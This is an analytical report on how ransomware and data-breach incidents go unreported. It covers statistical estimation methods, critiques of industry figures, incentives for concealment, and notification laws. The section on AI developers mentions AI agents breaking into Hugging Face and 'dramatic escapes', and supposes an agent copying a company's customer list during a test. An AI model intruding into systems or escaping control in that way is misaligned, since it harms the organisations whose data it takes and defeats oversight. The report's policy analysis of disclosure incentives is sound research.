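Biologists have long estimated the size of animal populations that they cannot count directly. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry the mark. Capture-recapture estimates of crime use two incomplete lists instead of two catches.

Suppose the police know of 60 ransomware attacks and a response firm knows of 50. Twenty attacks are on both lists, so the police knew about 20 of the firm's 50 cases, or 40%. If they also know about 40% of all other attacks, their 60 cases are 40% of the total:

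60 × 50 / 20 = 150 attacks

The two lists name 90 different attacks between them, which leaves 60 that are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the firm's clients are no more likely than other victims to call the police. This is doubtful, because a company that hires responders has probably suffered a serious attack, and its insurer may require a police report. Suppose instead that 40% of clients call the police but only 20% of other victims do. The 40 attacks on non-clients in the police list would then be 20% of all attacks on non-clients, so there would be 200 such attacks, and the total would rise to 250. The police would know about only 24% of attacks. The table shows the results under several assumptions.

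| Share of other victims that call the police | Attacks on other victims | All attacks | Share the police know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 130 | 46% |
| 40% | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| 20% | 200 | 250 | 24% |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 13% |

All four rows fit the same two lists, so researchers can't tell from those lists alone which row is right. If they also have a list of companies named on leak sites, they can check whether the companies on it that hired the response firm were more likely to have called the police, and correct for any difference. They still have to assume that the pattern is the same among companies that no leak site named.

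### Ransomware in the Netherlands, 2019 to 2022

Meurs and colleagues used this method to estimate ransomware attacks on Dutch businesses over four years. Their first list was 434 police reports, excluding attempted attacks and attacks on individuals. The second was 69 cases from the country's leading response firm, which handled about 54% of Dutch ransomware cases according to an earlier analysis. The third was 61 leak-site listings. After matching entries by company name, size and date, they had 477 separate attacks.

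They then fitted log-linear models, which describe how many attacks appear on each combination of lists and allow for the possibility that being on one list makes an attack more or less likely to be on another. They used the best model to estimate how many attacks were on none of the lists. They did this for large companies (more than 250 employees), medium ones (51 to 250) and small ones (50 or fewer).

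| Company size | On at least one list | Estimated total | Share on at least one list | Share in police records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57 | 138 | 41.4% | 35% |
| Medium | 88 | 219 | 40.2% | 34% |
| Small | 332 | 2,705 | 12.3% | 11% |

The 41.4% and 40.2% are the shares of attacks that appear on any of the three lists, including leak sites, where the criminals disclosed them. Meurs and colleagues mistakenly summarise these figures as the shares that companies reported to the police. By their counts, police records include 48 of the 57 listed attacks on large companies and 75 of the 88 on medium companies, so the police reporting rate is about 35% for large companies and 34% for medium ones.

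The estimates for large and medium companies are uncertain but usable. With 95% confidence, between 55 and 123 attacks on large companies were missing from every list, so the lists covered between 32% and 51% of attacks on those companies. For medium companies, they covered between 32% and 47%.

Meurs and colleagues rightly judge the small-company estimate unreliable. The number of attacks on no list could be from 1,273 to 7,057. The method depends on overlap between lists, and only ten of the small-company attacks in police records were also on another list, so a few more or fewer matches would change the estimate greatly. Small companies can seldom afford responders, and criminals may think them too obscure to name. Meurs and colleagues still expect small companies to report less often than large ones, and they have some other evidence. Deadbolt ransomware mainly hit individuals and small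 businesses, and only 2.8% to 5.1% of its victims went to the police.

Meurs and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the model. When they ignored the link between hiring the response firm and calling the police, the estimate of hidden attacks on large companies fell from 81 to 72, the direction we would expect from the invented example. When they allowed for a link between police reports and leak-site listings, it rose from 81 to 169, which would mean that the lists included only a quarter of attacks. This larger model did slightly better on one standard measure of fit, and the simpler one did better on another. They kept the simpler one because the larger implied almost 12,000 hidden attacks on small companies, and because the estimate for large companies went back to 81 once they left small companies out. The choice looks reasonable, but changing one assumption about overlap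 more than doubled the estimate for large companies.

Their results match the official Dutch survey only loosely, though they conclude that the match is close. They estimate that ransomware hit 1.3% of large companies a year, against an average of 3.2% in the survey, and 0.6% of medium companies, against 1.9%. They suggest that some survey respondents counted failed attempts or attacks on a supplier.

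The survey also fits poorly with police records. Among large companies that said they had been victims, 48.4% said they had gone to the police. The Netherlands has about 2,600 large companies, so the survey implies roughly 40 police reports from them each year. Meurs and colleagues found 48 in four years. Either many respondents were describing something other than a completed attack on their own company, or the police failed to record many reports.

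The best available estimate is that medium and large Dutch companies reported about a third of ransomware attacks to the police. Small companies probably reported a much smaller share. Victims of online fraud report even less often, at rates between 11.5% and 14% in studies from Britain, the United States, Portugal and the Netherlands. Reporting rates may differ in other countries, and the Dutch data end in 2022.

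### Are 86% of attacks hidden?

A much more dramatic figure in the press comes from BlackFog, which announced that about 86% of ransomware attacks in 2025 were never publicly reported. It counted 7,079 victims that were listed on leak sites but had not disclosed an attack. *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (Tarre, 2026) gives a count of 1,174 attacks that had become public in some other way, and 7,079 is about 86% of the combined total. In the first quarter of 2026, the counts were 2,160 undisclosed and 264 public, and CIO Dive wrote that companies had been keeping the vast majority of attacks secret.

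BlackFog counts an attack as undisclosed if it finds no public statement or news story, even if the victim has told the police, its regulator and every customer. The Dutch data suggest that such cases are common. Of the 40 large and medium companies that Meurs and colleagues found on leak sites, 24 were also in police records.

The ratio also leaves out victims that paid and told nobody. They don't appear on leak sites or in the news, so BlackFog counts them in neither of its numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a year. A hundred victims announce the attack, 300 refuse to pay and are listed on a leak site, and 600 pay quietly. BlackFog's method gives 300 out of 400, or 75% undisclosed, when the true figure is 90%. The next year there are again 1,000 attacks, but 300 more victims refuse to pay and are listed, leaving 300 that pay quietly. The method now gives 600 out of 700, or 86%.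 Secrecy seems to have increased, although the same number of victims announced their attacks.

BlackFog counted 40% more undisclosed attacks in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of public disclosures stayed at 306. Part of the rise may come from victims refusing to pay, since Coveware's clients paid less often that quarter than ever before.

The number of public disclosures also depends heavily on the law. BlackFog notes that healthcare made up 26% of disclosed attacks in that quarter but only 8% of those it found only on leak sites, and that Australia had 18% of disclosed attacks. It attributes both to strict notification rules. A worldwide ratio therefore averages across places and industries that require disclosure and those that don't.

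The share of attacks that never become public could be higher or lower than 86%. To measure it, researchers would need a list that includes victims that paid, and the best candidate is the criminals' own records. When police forces took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found data from victims that had paid to have it deleted. Researchers could calculate a disclosure rate, at least for that group's victims, by matching the names on the seized servers against police reports and public statements.

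### Why total harm is harder to estimate than the number of attacks

A few very expensive attacks account for much of the cost. The mean cost of recovery in Sophos's survey was $1.7 million, more than four times the median of $375,000. About 8% of victims spent between $5 million and $10 million, and another 2% between $10 million and $15 million. Even if they all spent the minimum for their range, that tenth of victims would account for about a third of the total cost.

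Multiplying the number of attacks by an average cost is therefore risky. A thousand hidden attacks would cost $375 million at Sophos's median and $1.7 billion at its mean. The mean is the right choice only if the hidden attacks resemble those in the survey. Many probably hit small firms and would cost less, but others may have hit large companies that paid millions to keep them quiet.

Ransoms are just as uneven. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment in Coveware's data rose 176% to $1.88 million, while the median fell to $150,000. The rise came from a handful of large payments, many by law firms whose confidential files criminals had stolen. Sophos reports a median payment of $769,000, about five times Coveware's, because it surveyed different victims over a different period. It also left ransom demands of $40 million or more out of its averages. Excluding extreme values is common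 because one odd answer can distort a result, but in ransomware the extreme cases may make up a large part of the total.

The official totals look implausibly low beside these figures. Of the 530 organisations that told Sophos what they had paid, 48% had paid $1 million or more. Those payments alone come to at least $250 million, nearly eight times the losses in all ransomware complaints the FBI's reporting centre received in 2025. Sophos's respondents come from 17 countries, while the FBI's figure mostly covers the United States, but the respondents are only a few hundred organisations.

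Nearly all these figures also leave out harm to anyone other than the attacked organisation. Sophos asked about the cost "to your organization", including downtime, staff time and lost opportunities. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a supplier to Britain's National Health Service. MSSP Alert reported that the attack led to cancelled procedures and urgent appeals for blood donors, and that some systems were still down three months later. If Synnovis had answered Sophos's question, it would have reported its own recovery costs but not the harm to patients whose procedures were cancelled.

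One attack can also reach thousands of other organisations. In spring 2026 the ShinyHunters group broke into Canvas, software that schools and universities use to run courses. This would appear in a leak-site count as one attack on one company, but according to BlackFog, the group claimed to have about 275 million records from nearly 9,000 institutions and replaced login pages with ransom messages during final exams.

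Harm may continue after someone pays a ransom. In June 2026, criminals stole customer records from the software company Klue, including its customers' business contacts and pricing details. Coveware says somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group had kept samples and the names of the customers. The customers still faced extortion, which no loss estimate made at the time of the payment could have included.

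A duty to notify affected parties directly would be meant to reach patients, students and a supplier's customers. Estimates of ransomware losses mostly leave these groups out, which makes the estimates a poor guide to how much such notices could be worth.

### How many attacks use AI?

The best-known estimate of the share of ransomware attacks carried out by criminals using AI is about 80%, but it is unreliable. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to criminals who used AI. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

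They reached the figure by labelling eight ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and adding up every attack by those groups, including 815 by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub and 314 by Akira. A group that had used AI once would therefore have all its attacks counted, and they gave no evidence that AI had played a part in each one. Some of the evidence for the labels was also poor. For Akira, they cited a web page with the words "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, but the period they were studying ended before then. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017 that did not use AI, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

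The paper's summary nonetheless said that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. By September 2025, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic came from real-world data. Security researchers including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins then ridiculed the paper, and MIT Sloan withdrew it (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*). MIT promised a revised version (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*).

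Beaumont also argued that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", because response firms trace attacks to stolen passwords and unpatched devices (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). But a criminal can use AI to write the email that steals a password or to find the unpatched device. Beaumont was also writing in late 2025, before agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That break-in shows that some AI systems can now carry out much of an intrusion themselves.

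The 2026 estimates are mostly surveys of what victims believe. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) covers the Ransomware Risk Report, an annual survey by the security company Semperis. In it, 84% of victims said attackers had used AI, and 44% said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a similar survey by Proofpoint, another security company. But victims see only the results of an attack, and they can't tell from a fluent phishing email whether it came from a chatbot or a criminal who writes well. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks.

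*AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents, repeats a claim by the security company Fortinet that victims increased by 389% in a year because criminals used AI tools. Most of that increase probably comes from how Fortinet counted, since BlackFog's leak-site count grew by only 37% in 2025. Even a real increase would not show that AI was the cause. The monitor nevertheless recorded the claim as an AI incident, with an AI-generated explanation.

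The FBI marked 22,364 of the complaints it received in 2025 as AI-related, about 2% of the total. The complaints cover every kind of internet crime, and fraud victims may be no better than ransomware victims at recognising AI, so the figure is no more useful than the surveys for estimating AI's role in ransomware.

As of late 2026, most ransomware groups probably use AI for something, if only to translate messages or write code. No one knows how often AI lets them carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. A good estimate would start with a random sample of confirmed attacks from police, incident responders and insurers. For each stage of each attack, investigators would record whether they had found direct evidence of AI use, such as prompts left in the malicious code or on a seized computer.

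AI developers' records are some of the best evidence of ransomware attacks that use AI. Investigators could match suspicious accounts to known victims to get a minimum count of these attacks. The count would miss attacks by criminals who download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer keeps no record of its use.

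## Why victims, their advisers and AI developers stay silent

Suppose a company discovers an attack that no outsider knows about. If it reports the attack, lawsuits, lost customers and paperwork will cost it $2 million. Call this cost D. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out, and the chance of that is p. If somebody does, the company pays D anyway, plus a penalty F for having kept quiet, which could be a fine or the anger of its customers. On average, silence is cheaper when

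p(D + F) < D

If D is $2 million and p is 20%, F must exceed $8 million before reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

Lawmakers can change the result by making discovery more likely, raising the penalty, or offering help to companies that report. If the police give a reporting company help worth $1 million, such as a key that unlocks its files, F needs to exceed only $3 million. A safe harbour that saved the company $1 million in legal costs would have the same effect, as long as only companies that reported could use it.

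| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed without help | Penalty needed with $1 million of help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than $2 million | Any penalty |
| 20% | More than $8 million | More than $3 million |
| 5% | More than $38 million | More than $18 million |
| 1% | More than $198 million | More than $98 million |

In this calculation, harm to other people counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer for the company. In practice, some managers report because they think it is right, and few could put a number on p.

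### What ransomware victims stand to lose

*Your Data is Stolen and Encrypted* (Hüsch et al., 2024), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest account of victims' fears. It draws on 42 interviews with victims and specialists, mostly in Britain. One victim was "so petrified" of clients finding out about the ransomware that it told them only of a "cyber incident". Its employees guessed the truth, and the company lost credibility. Another victim suffered a wave of further attacks after the press covered the first. An earlier RUSI paper, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), reports that victims also fear the criminals, who use aggressive language and methods to get them to pay.

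Paying a ransom gives victims more reason to stay silent. Victims that had refused to pay told Hüsch and colleagues that a payment would have damaged their relations with clients, and Computer Weekly describes the stigma as worst for companies that have paid. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told ITPro that paying the attackers, or buying the cryptocurrency to do it, can also violate sanctions. A victim that paid may therefore reveal its own offence by reporting the attack.

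A ransom also buys a lower chance of discovery, since payment usually keeps the victim off the leak site. Kolochenko said that a growing number of American companies settle quietly, especially with groups known for keeping their intrusions confidential.

Regulators make reporting more of a burden. British organisations must tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, if an attack affects personal data. The main complaint Hüsch and colleagues heard was how long its investigations took. One was still open two years after the attack, and some victims spent months not knowing whether they would be fined. Most accounts were negative, though one charity found the process "less terrifying" than it had expected. In some cases, government ministers also told local councils not to go public.

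Many victims doubt that they will get anything from the police in return for reporting. The director of one tiny business told the RUSI researchers that the police had recovered a stolen car within days but offered no help with ransomware. Another victim thought the officers did not know what an IP address was. Some victims also worry that investigators will delay the recovery by copying their machines, or will find something else the company would rather hide. Others had better experiences, and a victim in education called its police cyber unit "absolutely excellent". The LockBit takedown also gave British police more than 1,000 decryption keys for victims.

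Every victim in the RUSI study had dealt with the police in some way, so it provides little evidence about those that never call. *To report or not to report* (Matthijsse, van't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2025) describes a Dutch survey that includes some of them. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 189 freelancers and owners of small and medium-sized firms that ransomware had hit, and 2,496 that it had not. When shown a hypothetical attack, 92.2% of the second group said they would contact the police. Only 17.5% of the real victims had done so, and only 4.2% had made an official report.

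When asked why they had not gone to the police, 49.4% of those victims said they had solved the problem themselves or with someone else's help. Another 18.4% thought the police would do nothing. No other reason reached 8%, so stigma seems to matter much less to very small businesses than to the organisations RUSI interviewed. Most of the attacks were also minor. Of the 171 victims that gave a figure for their costs, excluding any ransom, 149 had lost less than €5,000 or nothing. The invented attack was more frightening, with a demand for 1% or 25% of annual turnover, which probably explains part of the gap between what people said they would do and what victims did.

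A freelancer who has restored her files from a backup may not report the attack if it means spending an hour on the phone to the police. Useful help would probably do more than a large fine to persuade her. A well-known company has more to fear from publicity, so the offer of a decryption key may not be enough to make it report.

### Lawyers, insurers and negotiators

A company under attack seldom decides alone what to say. In the United States, it often hands the response to a lawyer known as a breach coach, partly because of legal privilege. Courts there generally let a company withhold its confidential communications with its lawyers, and documents prepared because it expects to be sued, from the people suing it. If the lawyer hires the technical investigator, the company can argue that the investigator's report is privileged, whereas the people suing could probably obtain the report if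 the company had hired the investigator itself.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others, conducted between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Many lawyers had lost confidence in legal privilege after a 2020 ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One. One said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

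When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it. One lawyer asked for a report without adjectives or adverbs. One investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers were least likely to request a report when the client's security had been very poor, so the incidents others could learn the most from are the least likely to be recorded in writing.

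The same caution limits what everyone else learns. Insurers almost never receive written findings, though they pay for much of the work. According to one broker, lawyers would show insurers slides but would not let them take photographs. Insurers mostly accept this because they would have to pay if a leaked report helped somebody win a lawsuit. Lawyers cooperate more with regulators that can do their clients more harm. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which his client would have to deal with again, but many thought complying with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was not worth it. Business partners whose data may be at risk often get only a brief spoken update.

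British victims described similar restrictions to Hüsch and colleagues. Lawyers let one education organisation say it had suffered a cyber attack, but not that the attack was ransomware. Another victim wanted to tell a friend at a different institution which internet addresses to block, but legal advice prevented it.

Interviews like these cannot show how common each practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Most of their evidence concerns the details of an attack rather than its existence. Privilege doesn't excuse a company from giving a legally required breach notice, but a company with no written findings has less to include in it.

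Lawyers may worry too much about lawsuits. Most cyber incidents never lead to one, and few lawsuits reach the stage at which a company must hand over documents. Advisers' own incentives may explain some of this excess caution. Insurers regularly send cases to a few law firms, which choose the investigators, so an investigator that annoys those firms can lose much of its business. A lawyer may also be blamed if a frank report helps someone sue a client, but is unlikely to be blamed if the same attack later succeeds against another company.

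They propose barring plaintiffs from using a company's response to an attack as evidence against it, while requiring the company to publish a standard set of facts. Companies could then investigate candidly without keeping the incident secret.

Insurers also contribute to silence, because victims who already have a team of experts gain less by calling the police. Insured victims in the RUSI study were overwhelmingly positive about their insurers, which quickly found them responders and lawyers and covered the bills.

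Professional negotiators commonly get the ransom down by about 40%, and they advise on whether a group is likely to keep its promise to delete stolen data. There is little evidence that negotiators urge clients to hide attacks, but clients have trouble checking what they do. ITPro reported that one negotiator, Angelo Martino, went to jail after secretly working with ransomware operators against the victims he represented.

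### When somebody finds out

Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, received the best-known punishment for hiding a breach. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating Uber's data security after an earlier hack, two hackers broke into data that the company kept on Amazon's servers. Sullivan treated the break-in as a "bug bounty", the reward companies offer researchers who report flaws, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025).

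A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstruction of justice and misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime. Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* reports a sentence of three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld both convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (March 2025) and declined to rehear the case that November. In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear it.

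The fine is far smaller than the cost of a large breach, but Sullivan had to pay it himself and now has a criminal record. Companies bear most of the costs in the model, but individual managers make the decision, so a small personal risk may influence managers more than a large corporate fine. The case is a weaker warning to most ransomware victims, who have no federal investigation to obstruct. Misprision requires active steps to hide a crime, so silence alone would not usually qualify.

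CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) summarises research by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne on attacks on listed American companies from 2010 to 2015. They compared what happened to share prices when companies disclosed an attack and when outsiders discovered one that the company had known about and withheld.

| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then discovered |
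|---|---|---|
| Average fall over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average fall over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The researchers conclude that companies hide their worst attacks. The companies' own damage estimates also support this, as does an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. But the researchers could study only hidden attacks that somebody later found, and a bad attack is probably easier to find than a minor one. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself.

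Under either explanation, a company can expect to lose less by staying silent. If the attacks were equally bad, the whole difference was a penalty for concealment. A company would then lose 0.72% of its value by disclosing an attack and 3.56% if caught hiding it, so its expected loss would be smaller with silence whenever the chance of discovery was below about 20%. If the hidden attacks were simply worse, investors imposed no penalty for concealment, and the expected loss would be smaller with silence unless discovery was certain.

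Amir, Levi and Livne also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. This figure depends on a theoretical model of how managers behave, so it is much less reliable than the share-price evidence. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance.

The risk of lawsuits seems to discourage some companies from disclosing attacks and encourage others to do so. The researchers think fear of being sued is probably the real reason for most non-disclosure, but companies in high-technology industries, which face more lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. A company that expects to be sued may not want to explain in court why it hid the attack.

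Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on their knowledge of undisclosed attacks, but less so where state law clearly required the company to report. Clear rules seem to restrain managers more than rules that depend on their judgement. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that shares fell only briefly after the public learned of a company's first hack. Neither of these later studies repeats the comparison between withheld and disclosed attacks, so the 3.56% figure comes from one set of cases, more than a decade old.

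### Why AI developers may have more reason to stay silent

There is little direct evidence about how AI developers decide what to disclose, but judging by the model, their chance of being found out can be very low. Ransomware criminals announce themselves to their victims and often to the public. Ordinary data thieves get noticed too. The retailer Target confirmed a large theft of card details after customers and card companies had revealed it, and LinkedIn acknowledged a breach after hackers posted millions of its users' encrypted passwords. An AI agent that copied a travel agency's customer list during a test would have no reason to post it. The agency might never notice, or might see only a connection from an unfamiliar address. At a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $198 million.

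Disclosure may also harm a developer more than a ransomware victim. One victim in the RUSI study received sympathy, but a developer has to admit that its own system did the damage, and that admission could be the best evidence against it in court. Laws that make it easier to sue developers would therefore increase what they stand to lose by disclosing. If concealed harm has a 20% chance of being discovered, every extra $1 million of liability requires another $4 million in penalties for concealment to keep disclosure cheaper. Legislators could avoid this by reducing the liability of developers that come forward promptly, though the people harmed might then recover less.

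Competition also discourages AI developers from disclosing incidents. If one developer publishes its incidents and its rival does not, customers and investors may wrongly conclude that the first has the more dangerous product. Executives who own shares or need to raise money therefore have a personal reason to keep incidents private.

The most worrying incentive is for developers to avoid looking for harm. Suppose an agent has done harm that would cost its developer $2 million to disclose, an outsider has a 20% chance of discovering it, and the penalty for concealment is a further $10 million. Concealment would then cost $2.4 million on average, so a developer that knows about the harm should disclose it. But a developer that never searched its logs has concealed nothing, so it faces only a 20% chance of paying the $2 million, or $400,000 on average. Raising the penalty for concealment would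 not change this, so a law would need to require a minimum amount of searching, much as Arnold and Llerena propose for risk assessments.

Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies would skip cybersecurity tests for fear of creating evidence, because the tests protect the company. One lawyer, though, did tell a security firm to leave a damning assessment in draft. AI developers also have good reasons to study how their agents misbehave, since few customers want an agent that ignores instructions. But developers can learn a lot from a few examples without tracing everyone the agent harmed.

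### Why they might disclose anyway

Secrets are hard to keep in a large company. If ten employees know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. With fifty employees, the chance is about 64%. Nondisclosure agreements and loyalty lower these chances, but an AI developer that expects worried staff to talk may prefer to publish its own account first.

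Openness can also help a company. Interviewees in the RUSI study thought the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had benefited from media attention after an attack, while the outsourcing company Capita was heavily criticised for saying too little about its own. An IT director who kept the data protection regulator informed without being asked believed this had made the whole process easier. That benefit should matter more to leading AI developers than to most ransomware victims, because the developers will deal with the same few officials for years. McGregor also argued to Bloomberg Government that careful companies get blamed for careless ones. If so, careful companies have a reason to want everyone's incidents counted.

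Developers may also disclose incidents to influence coming laws. A company that discloses voluntarily can argue that nobody needs to compel it, or can help legislators decide which incidents to cover. Nobody has measured how strong this motive is. Several developers disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026, so the reasons to disclose sometimes outweigh the reasons to stay silent.

These motives mostly encourage public statements and reports to officials. A developer that publishes a detailed account of its model's dramatic escape can look responsible, and may even advertise how capable the model is. A private letter to a travel agency that the model harmed brings the developer no such credit and gives the agency evidence for a lawsuit.

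## What laws requiring notice to individuals have achieved

Companies gain little by writing to people whose data they have lost, so every American state and the European Union require it by law. These laws probably reduce identity theft a little, but it is much less clear that the letters are the reason. Many recipients do nothing, and some of the benefit may come from companies taking more care when they know a regulator will hear about a breach.

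### Three sets of rules

All 50 American states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands have breach notification laws, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). The law that applies depends on where the affected person lives, so a shop in Oregon that loses a Californian's data must follow California's law. Some states require a company to send notices whenever an unauthorised person has probably acquired the data, while others let it skip them if it thinks harm is unlikely. Nearly all the laws exempt encrypted data.

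The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal medical privacy law, covers health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and their contractors. If someone improperly accesses unencrypted patient records, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The Department of Health and Human Services applies this presumption to ransomware that locks patient records, even if nobody has found signs of copying. A hospital that can't tell what the attackers did must therefore notify its patients, whereas a retailer with the same doubt in a state with a harm test might decide it needn't notify anyone.

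Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers reports to the data protection authority, and Article 34 covers notices to individuals. If a company decides that a breach is not serious enough to notify individuals, the authority can order it to do so.

| | US state laws | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorised acquisition of personal data; in some states, only if harm is likely | Improper access to unencrypted health data, unless compromise is improbable | Report: any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Notice: a high risk |
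| Deadline | Often "without unreasonable delay"; 30 days in California, 60 in Texas | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Report: 72 hours. Notice: without undue delay |
| Recipient | Affected residents; in most states, the attorney general too | Patients; the health department; local media if a breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | The data protection authority; affected individuals |
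| Penalty | Up to $25,000 per breach in Idaho and $500,000 in Florida; some states let consumers sue | Fines of up to about $2 million a year for repeated violations of one rule; patients cannot sue under HIPAA | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; individuals can claim compensation |

Even a fixed deadline doesn't guarantee a quick letter. Ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a company that processes American medical claims, in February 2024. The company began mailing letters to patients in late July, after months working out whose records the attackers had copied. The reported number of people affected eventually reached 192.7 million, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026).

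### The European proposal to report fewer breaches

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's data rules. Companies would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). The reporting threshold would then match the one for notifying individuals, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*.

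The member states' governments at first resisted the longer deadline, keeping 72 hours in their early drafts so that authorities would hear quickly about breaches of highly sensitive data. The Council of the EU's June 2026 working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, shows that they moved to 96 hours after several governments asked for more simplification. That draft also included the higher threshold.

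EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want each country to run its own reporting portal instead of the single European portal the Commission proposed. The European Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides will then negotiate. Until they finish, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain law.

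Europe's data protection authorities support both changes, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They would have fewer minor reports to read but would lose a check on companies' judgement. Suppose a chain of gyms loses its members' addresses and health questionnaires, and rates the risk as moderate when it is high. At present the chain must report the breach to the authority, which can order it to tell the members. Under the proposal it would tell neither the authority nor the members, and the authority would have no report that could reveal the mistake.

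### Identity theft

The best-known study, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), found that American breach laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. It compared states as their laws came into force between 2002 and 2009, using the number of identity theft complaints to the FTC from each state in each half-year.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. Suppose two states each start with 1,000 identity theft complaints, and complaints rise to 1,100 in the state that adopts a law and to 1,170 in the other. Complaints have risen in both, but the state with the law has 6% fewer than we would expect from the change in the other state.

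The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was already a serious problem there. In a draft of the study, Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not act sooner. Chance played a large part in the timing. Joe Simitian, a sponsor of California's law, attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and an unrelated concern with digital signatures.

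The estimate is sensitive to the data and the measure used, though. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an early version of the study, using data up to 2007, put the reduction at 2%. That version found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. With two more years of data, the draft put the fall at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When Romanosky and colleagues analysed complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the fall was about 4% and marginally significant.

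The details are also puzzling. One year after a law took effect, complaints were down by about 3%, but there was no clear effect after six months or eighteen. If companies had permanently improved their security, the benefit should have lasted. Stricter laws did no better than weak ones, and nearly all the benefit was in the more urban states.

Romanosky and colleagues describe the result as a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but they measured complaints about identity theft of every kind. If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the highest share they cite, a 6.1% fall in the total means theft caused by breaches fell by about 17%. An FTC survey linked only 12% of thefts to dealings with companies. If that share were right, the laws would have had to prevent about half of those thefts, which is hard to believe. But 56% of victims in the survey didn't know how the thief had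 got their details, so the true share could be much higher.

Complaints also undercount identity theft. The FTC received about 248,000 in 2005, when a survey estimated 8.9 million victims, so fewer than 3% of victims complained. A breach notice might prompt more victims to complain, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The result held when Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for growing awareness by counting newspaper articles that mentioned identity theft, but those counts are a poor measure of whether breach notices prompt complaints.

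The fall in complaints was worth an estimated $87 million a year. If all identity theft had fallen by the same 5.7%, the saving would have been about $3.2 billion. Neither figure includes any benefit to victims who noticed the theft sooner, and victims generally lose less when they notice early.

By the end of 2009, only five states lacked a law, so the study relied heavily on comparing early adopters with late ones. Econometricians have since shown that such comparisons can give misleading results when a law's effect changes over time. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by Aniket Kesari using a better-suited method. Kesari compared states that adopted a law with a weighted mixture of other states whose complaints had followed a similar path. Kesari also separated the laws by their provisions.

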